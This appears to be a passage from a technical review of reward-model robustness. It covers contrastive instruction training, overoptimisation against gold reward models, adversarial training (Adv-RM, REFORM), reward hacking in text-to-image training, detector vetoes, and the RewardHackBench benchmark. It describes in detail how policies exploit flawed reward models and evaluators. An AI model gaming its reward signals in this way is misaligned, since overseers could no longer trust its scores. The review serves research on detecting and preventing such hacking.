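Neither property implies the other. For example, an evaluator could subtract one point for each false statement in the response, whatever the question was. Bullet points and a friendly tone would not change the score, so the evaluator is invariant. But "the subtractive primaries are cyan, magenta and yellow" and "the additive primaries are red, green and blue" are both true, so they would get the same score whether the question was about subtractive or additive primaries.

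| Evaluator | Ignores style | Ranks the colour answers correctly under both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts false statements | yes | no |
| Gives 10 points for answering the question and 1 for each bullet point | no | yes |
| Gives 10 points for answering the question | yes | yes |
| Counts bullet points | no | no |

The evaluator that counts false statements could do well on many benchmarks because the wrong answer often contains an error. DynaCF would give this evaluator a sensitivity score of zero on every pair it ranks correctly, so those pairs would keep their full weight. Mao and colleagues' estimate would detect the problem, because the evaluator's preferences are the same under every prompt and $d$ would equal the whole lead. But that estimate uses other prompts from the dataset, so a model that responds only to the topic could still appear to make good use of the prompt.

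Lu and colleagues come closest to measuring the two properties separately. In one test, two versions of a helpful answer had the same content but different lengths. The standard nine-billion-parameter model preferred the shorter version 24.6% of the time and CARP 48.0%, close to the 50% expected from a model unaffected by length. In the other test, both versions were long but one drifted off topic. The standard model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time and CARP 64.2%.

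CARP nearly eliminated the preference for longer answers but still favoured the answer that drifted off topic in more than a third of cases. The second test also keeps the prompt fixed, so an evaluator could pass it by penalising digressions in general. Ruling that out requires scoring the same two answers under a second prompt that makes the other answer better.

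## Whether the gains survive a policy that optimises against the evaluator

Most tests of whether a reward model uses the instruction rely on fixed outputs. A policy in training keeps producing new ones, and it drifts towards whatever the evaluator overrates. Few studies have tested whether contrastive training remains effective under this optimisation. In the closest test, RRM's unrelated contrasts were a strong defence, though weaker than training on the reward model's own errors. In image generation, policies have also exploited rewards that check the prompt.

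### The standard of evidence

Asking people to judge a policy's outputs at every stage of training is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a substitute in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it, a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. It labels pairs of responses, which are used to train smaller proxy reward models, and a policy is then trained against one of the proxies. Researchers score the policy's outputs with both models throughout training. The usual sign of reward hacking is a proxy score that keeps rising after the gold score has peaked. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two scores as the amount of over-optimisation.

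To test contrastive training this way, researchers need two proxies that differ only in the contrastive examples. The base model, preference data, policy and prompts should be the same. If the method reduces reward hacking, the gold score should peak higher or start to fall later. The comparison should use the gold curves because the two proxies may score on different scales.

A gold model that shares a bias with the proxies, such as scoring long answers too highly, will miss the exploits that depend on that bias, so human ratings or a different kind of judge are a useful check. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares whole distributions of scores rather than means, because comparing means overlooks disagreements about the highest-scoring outputs, which affect the policy most.

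The policy results from earlier contrastive studies mostly fall short of this standard. The experiments with RRM and with the chatbot trained on near-misses compared finished policies, and the real-robot experiment did not include a reward model trained without altered commands for comparison.

### Why accuracy and one selection test are weaker evidence

Benchmark accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that different errors affect a policy in different ways. For instance, an error about an output the policy never produces may do no harm.

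A reward model that ranks responses correctly can also be of little use for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tracked proxy and true reward during policy training and found that accuracy alone did not predict gains in true reward. Reward variance, meaning how widely the scores spread over the starting policy's responses, was a better predictor, and variance and accuracy together were the best. If every right answer leads by 0.01 points, accuracy is perfect but the policy has almost nothing to learn from. In long runs, policies trained on a proxy stopped gaining true reward earlier than policies trained on the true reward itself, and their true reward sometimes fell. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak correlation between accuracy and policy performance.

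Best-of-N selection puts only a little pressure on the reward model. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw and scores 5 points above all the others. Best-of-16 would pick such a response 1.6% of the time, and best-of-64 would pick one 6.2% of the time. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.5$, would multiply the exploit's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and produce it 96% of the time.

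*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general analysis. When a reward model misjudges the best outputs, the policy's win rate can look acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapse as the divergence grows. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is only about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 3.2 for 64.

However, selection isn't always the gentler test. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a model small enough that every outcome can be calculated exactly. It compares two proxies whose largest errors are the same size. One overrates bad outputs that are rare at the start, and the other overrates an output that is already common. The true reward starts at 0.31.

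With the first proxy, flexible optimisation of the policy raises the true reward to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as the pressure increases. A restricted method, which stands in for changing the prompt, ends at 0.60. With the second proxy, flexible optimisation and selection both reduce the true reward as they increasingly favour the common output. The restricted method can lower it to 0.04 while the proxy reward is 0.87. A good result with one optimisation method therefore doesn't show that a reward model is safe to use with another.

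### Adversarial training

Contrasts with altered instructions target errors that researchers expect. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a policy to find errors that nobody had anticipated. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and rewards an adversarial policy for responses that the first scores highly and the second scores poorly:

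$$R_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y) & \text{if } R_1(x, y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x, y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the ordinary policy's responses, and $C$ ensures that the second case is always worse than the first. The method keeps only responses on which the two models disagree far more than usual. Each becomes the rejected response in a new pair, and an above-average response from the ordinary policy becomes the chosen one. The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

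Disagreement between reward models is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is extreme. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among adversarial ones.

The attack also worked on three released reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. Human annotators confirmed that the response with the higher reward was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The higher-reward responses had obvious defects, such as malformed or repetitive text.

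Bukharin and colleagues first turned RRM's method into an attack, pairing prompts with responses taken from other prompts to see whether a reward model would score them too highly. The attack failed on all 128 prompts, which fits the evidence that recent reward models rarely mistake one topic for another. They then trained a policy against a reward model that had learned from RRM's data, and tracked the policy's scores from independent evaluators during training. They describe RRM as a strong baseline, so its contrasts seem to help even though the mistakes they directly correct are rare. If the contrasts also weaken general preferences, such as the one for length, that would explain both results.

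Adv-RM made training much more stable than RRM did. On real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic setup, which used a gold reward model and three training runs, Adv-RM raised the best gold score only slightly and mostly helped by preventing the later decline. Its RewardBench average was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary reward model, so the benchmark barely reflected the difference in training stability.

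The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training. It can miss errors that both reward models share. Adding far more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike.

### Reward-guided failure discovery

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for a reward model's errors one token at a time. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to give good responses. At each step, it considers the policy's five most likely next tokens and favours those that lower the reward model's score. The result should be a good response that the reward model underrates. REFORM also uses a second policy, trained on reversed preferences, and favours tokens that raise the score, which produces bad responses that the reward model overrates.

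REFORM does this for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, keeps the variants that reverse the reward model's ranking, and retrains on them with corrected labels. On one dataset, this increased the training set from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, whereas the researchers' version of RRM used 340,296 pairs.

They then made the test responses wordier or more repetitive, or changed their spelling or capitalisation. On average, REFORM's accuracy fell less than that of RRM or an ordinary reward model, although it did slightly worse on capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other.

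The policy results are encouraging but don't test for hacking under strong optimisation. With best-of-16 selection, DPO and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, REFORM led to responses that were as safe as, or slightly safer than, those obtained with the ordinary reward model. But the reinforcement learning run stopped early, and the study doesn't report how quality changed as optimisation increased.

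REFORM's labels could also cause problems later in training. Some of its "good" responses are refusals full of spelling mistakes, which the reward model learns to rank above fluent harmful answers. That ranking is reasonable, but a reward model that learns to overlook garbled text may not discourage a policy from producing it. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that the starting policy doesn't write such text and that the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the starting one, but this protection weakens as optimisation moves the policy further away.

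Neither method changes the instruction. Both take their negatives from cases where the evaluator fails, as does retraining an image–text scorer on its policy's mistakes.

### Policies also exploit rewards that check the prompt

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator, Janus-Pro, with several rewards and tracked other quality measures during training. The rewards included HPS, which predicts which pictures people will prefer; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects; and ORM, which comes from a vision–language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

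Each reward mainly improved the measures most like itself. Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and its measurements began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training with the detector or ORM produced simple scenes with centred objects, while scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier but did not remove the problem.

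All of these rewards allowed distorted, duplicated or merged objects, such as people with extra limbs. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible faults. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. A badly bent tennis racket can still be recognisable, so rewarding its presence doesn't train the policy to draw it properly.

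The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, is an extra reward equal to the probability that a vision–language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. An automatic procedure used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the wording of the question. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs.

The table shows the seven-billion-parameter generator's scores on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates pictures from 0 to 1. The scores after the arrows are from training with ArtifactReward added.

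| Training reward | Match with the prompt | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.66 |
| Detector | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.65 |

ArtifactReward improved realism every time, but it usually lowered aesthetic ratings somewhat in the runs that used HPS. The evidence that policies hacked ORM is weaker than the evidence that they hacked HPS, because the ORM-trained generator beat its starting point on both measures in the table. The evidence for ORM hacking is that other quality measures fell during training and the pictures had faults.

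The study shows that a reward based on checking the picture against the prompt can still be hacked, since a picture can contain everything the prompt mentions and still be badly drawn. It does not compare versions of one reward model trained with and without altered prompts.

### Rubric checks and vetoes

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, combined a preference reward with a faithfulness reward. They trained the preference model, Arena RM, on about five million human votes. For faithfulness, a vision–language model answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each prompt, 18 on average, and the reward measured the share it answered "yes".

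Training the generator FLUX.2 on preferences alone kept raising the reward, but an independent judge's ratings soon levelled off and then fell. The judge increasingly preferred the starting generator's pictures for faithfulness to the prompt. When Arena RM was the reward model, aesthetic quality did not decline, so the generator had gained reward by making attractive pictures that left out requested content.

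Training on faithfulness alone did even worse, because the pictures lost detail and style. Using both rewards worked better but led to another exploit, in which the policy added objects that made the requested content easier to recognise. One prompt specified that toys should appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the policy also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The researchers therefore penalised unrequested content, but only when the prompt required strict adherence.

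After examining 205 failures, they found two more exploits: garbled lettering, and photographic pictures where the prompt had asked for another style. They built a detector for each. If a detector finds the fault and the prompt makes it relevant, the preference reward $z$ becomes

$$\bar{z} = z - \max(z, 0)$$

A positive reward drops to zero and a negative one stays unchanged. Passing the check adds no reward, so the policy has no incentive to optimise for the detector itself.

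The table gives the win rate against the starting generator on 1,000 prompts, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. PickScore is an older public preference model.

| Reward | With Arena RM | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Faithfulness only (no preference model) | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| The same, plus the penalty for unrequested content | 64.2% | 58.1% |
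| The same, plus detectors as vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| The same, but with detectors as added rewards | 52.6% | 41.9% |

Vetoes worked far better than rewarding the policy for passing the detectors, but they did not raise the overall win rate. They changed which comparisons the policy won, with more wins for faithfulness and clean lettering. Averaging the weights of the policies trained with and without vetoes gave the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%.

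Each win rate comes from the best of five checkpoints, chosen by the same judge, so the table would not reveal a decline later in training. The researchers also ran each experiment only once. Blind votes by users provide a more independent check. On the Arena leaderboard, FLUX.2 rose from 1,133 points to 1,190 without vetoes, and to 1,202 with the averaged weights. The difference between the last two scores is within the margin of error.

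### RewardHackBench

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of failure. Each pair contains a good response and an attractive but flawed one. For the legal and compliance pairs, two lawyers helped write the questions and good answers, and a language model then added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure. The other 419 pairs come from an older benchmark that also supplied part of RewardBench.

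Eight openly available scalar reward models chose the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs overall. The table shows seven of the patterns.

| Flaw in the attractive response | Average over eight models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a similar but different prompt | 66.5% | 45%, 90% |
| Follows an altered version of the instruction | 67.7% | 43%, 96% |
| Is engaging but doesn't follow the instruction | 65.8% | 43%, 87% |
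| Cites invented legal sources | 76.8% | 34%, 98% |
| Omits part of a legal test | 62.0% | 46%, 79% |
| Removes appropriate caveats | 60.0% | 21%, 77% |
| States false facts confidently | 71.8% | 62%, 81% |

Instruction contrasts directly address the first three patterns. The first two are near-misses, and several of the models did no better than guessing on them. The other patterns involve flaws that would be flaws under any instruction. Comparing one response under two instructions does not teach a model to penalise such a flaw, because the flaw is present on both sides of the comparison. To learn that, the model needs a flawed and a sound response to the same instruction.

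A reward model can be good at rejecting one kind of flawed response and bad at rejecting another. GRM-Llama-3.2 rejected 93% of the responses to altered instructions but only 21% of those that left out caveats. The smaller InternLM2 model rejected 94% of the responses with invented sources but only 46% of those to altered instructions.

HARVE, the accompanying remedy, changes a reward model without retraining it. A scalar reward model computes its score as $w^\top h$, where $h$ is its final internal state and $w$ is a list of weights. For each of a model's three or four weakest legal patterns, HARVE takes training pairs that the model ranked wrongly and averages the difference in $h$ between the flawed and good responses. It then removes those directions from the weights:

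$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ picks out the part of $w$ that lies along the averaged differences, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit raised accuracy on the targeted patterns by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 7.4 for the better of two fine-tuning baselines. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose for seven of the eight models, though it sometimes fell in individual subjects. For example, GRM-Llama-3.2 lost 7 points in mathematics.

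HARVE used no examples of off-instruction answers, yet six of the eight models became better at rejecting them. RM-Mistral's accuracy on the first two patterns in the table rose from 47% to 65%. As with RRM, weakening a general preference may have let the model use information about the instruction that it already encoded. But Liu and colleagues did not use the edited models to select answers or train a policy, so a policy might still find other directions to exploit.

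### Hacks that instruction contrasts cannot prevent

Contrasts can help when an output is attractive but doesn't follow the instruction, such as a glossy picture of four apples when the prompt asked for three. They might also help with the toy horse, because a near-miss prompt asking for a solid toy beside the cup would fit that picture better than the original prompt does. An evaluator trained on the pair could learn the difference.

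Training on altered instructions offers no protection when the original instruction is badly written. Suppose a robot told to "clear the table" pushes the dishes onto the floor. The table is clear, so a reward model that applies the command literally will give a high score. It will also correctly give a low score for "clear the shelf" or "set the table". Training on those altered commands would make the model more certain of its judgement, but someone would still have to add the missing requirement that the dishes stay intact.

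Nor can contrasts reveal a defect that the evaluator cannot perceive. If two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, produce the same internal representation $\phi$, then for any scoring function $F$,

$$\phi(y_1) = \phi(y_2) \quad \Rightarrow \quad F(x, \phi(y_1)) = F(x, \phi(y_2)) \ \text{ for every instruction } x$$

No set of altered instructions can teach a reward model to distinguish two outcomes that look identical in its input. For example, a robot's camera may not show that a cup has cracked on its far side. Detecting the crack would take another camera angle or a different sensor.
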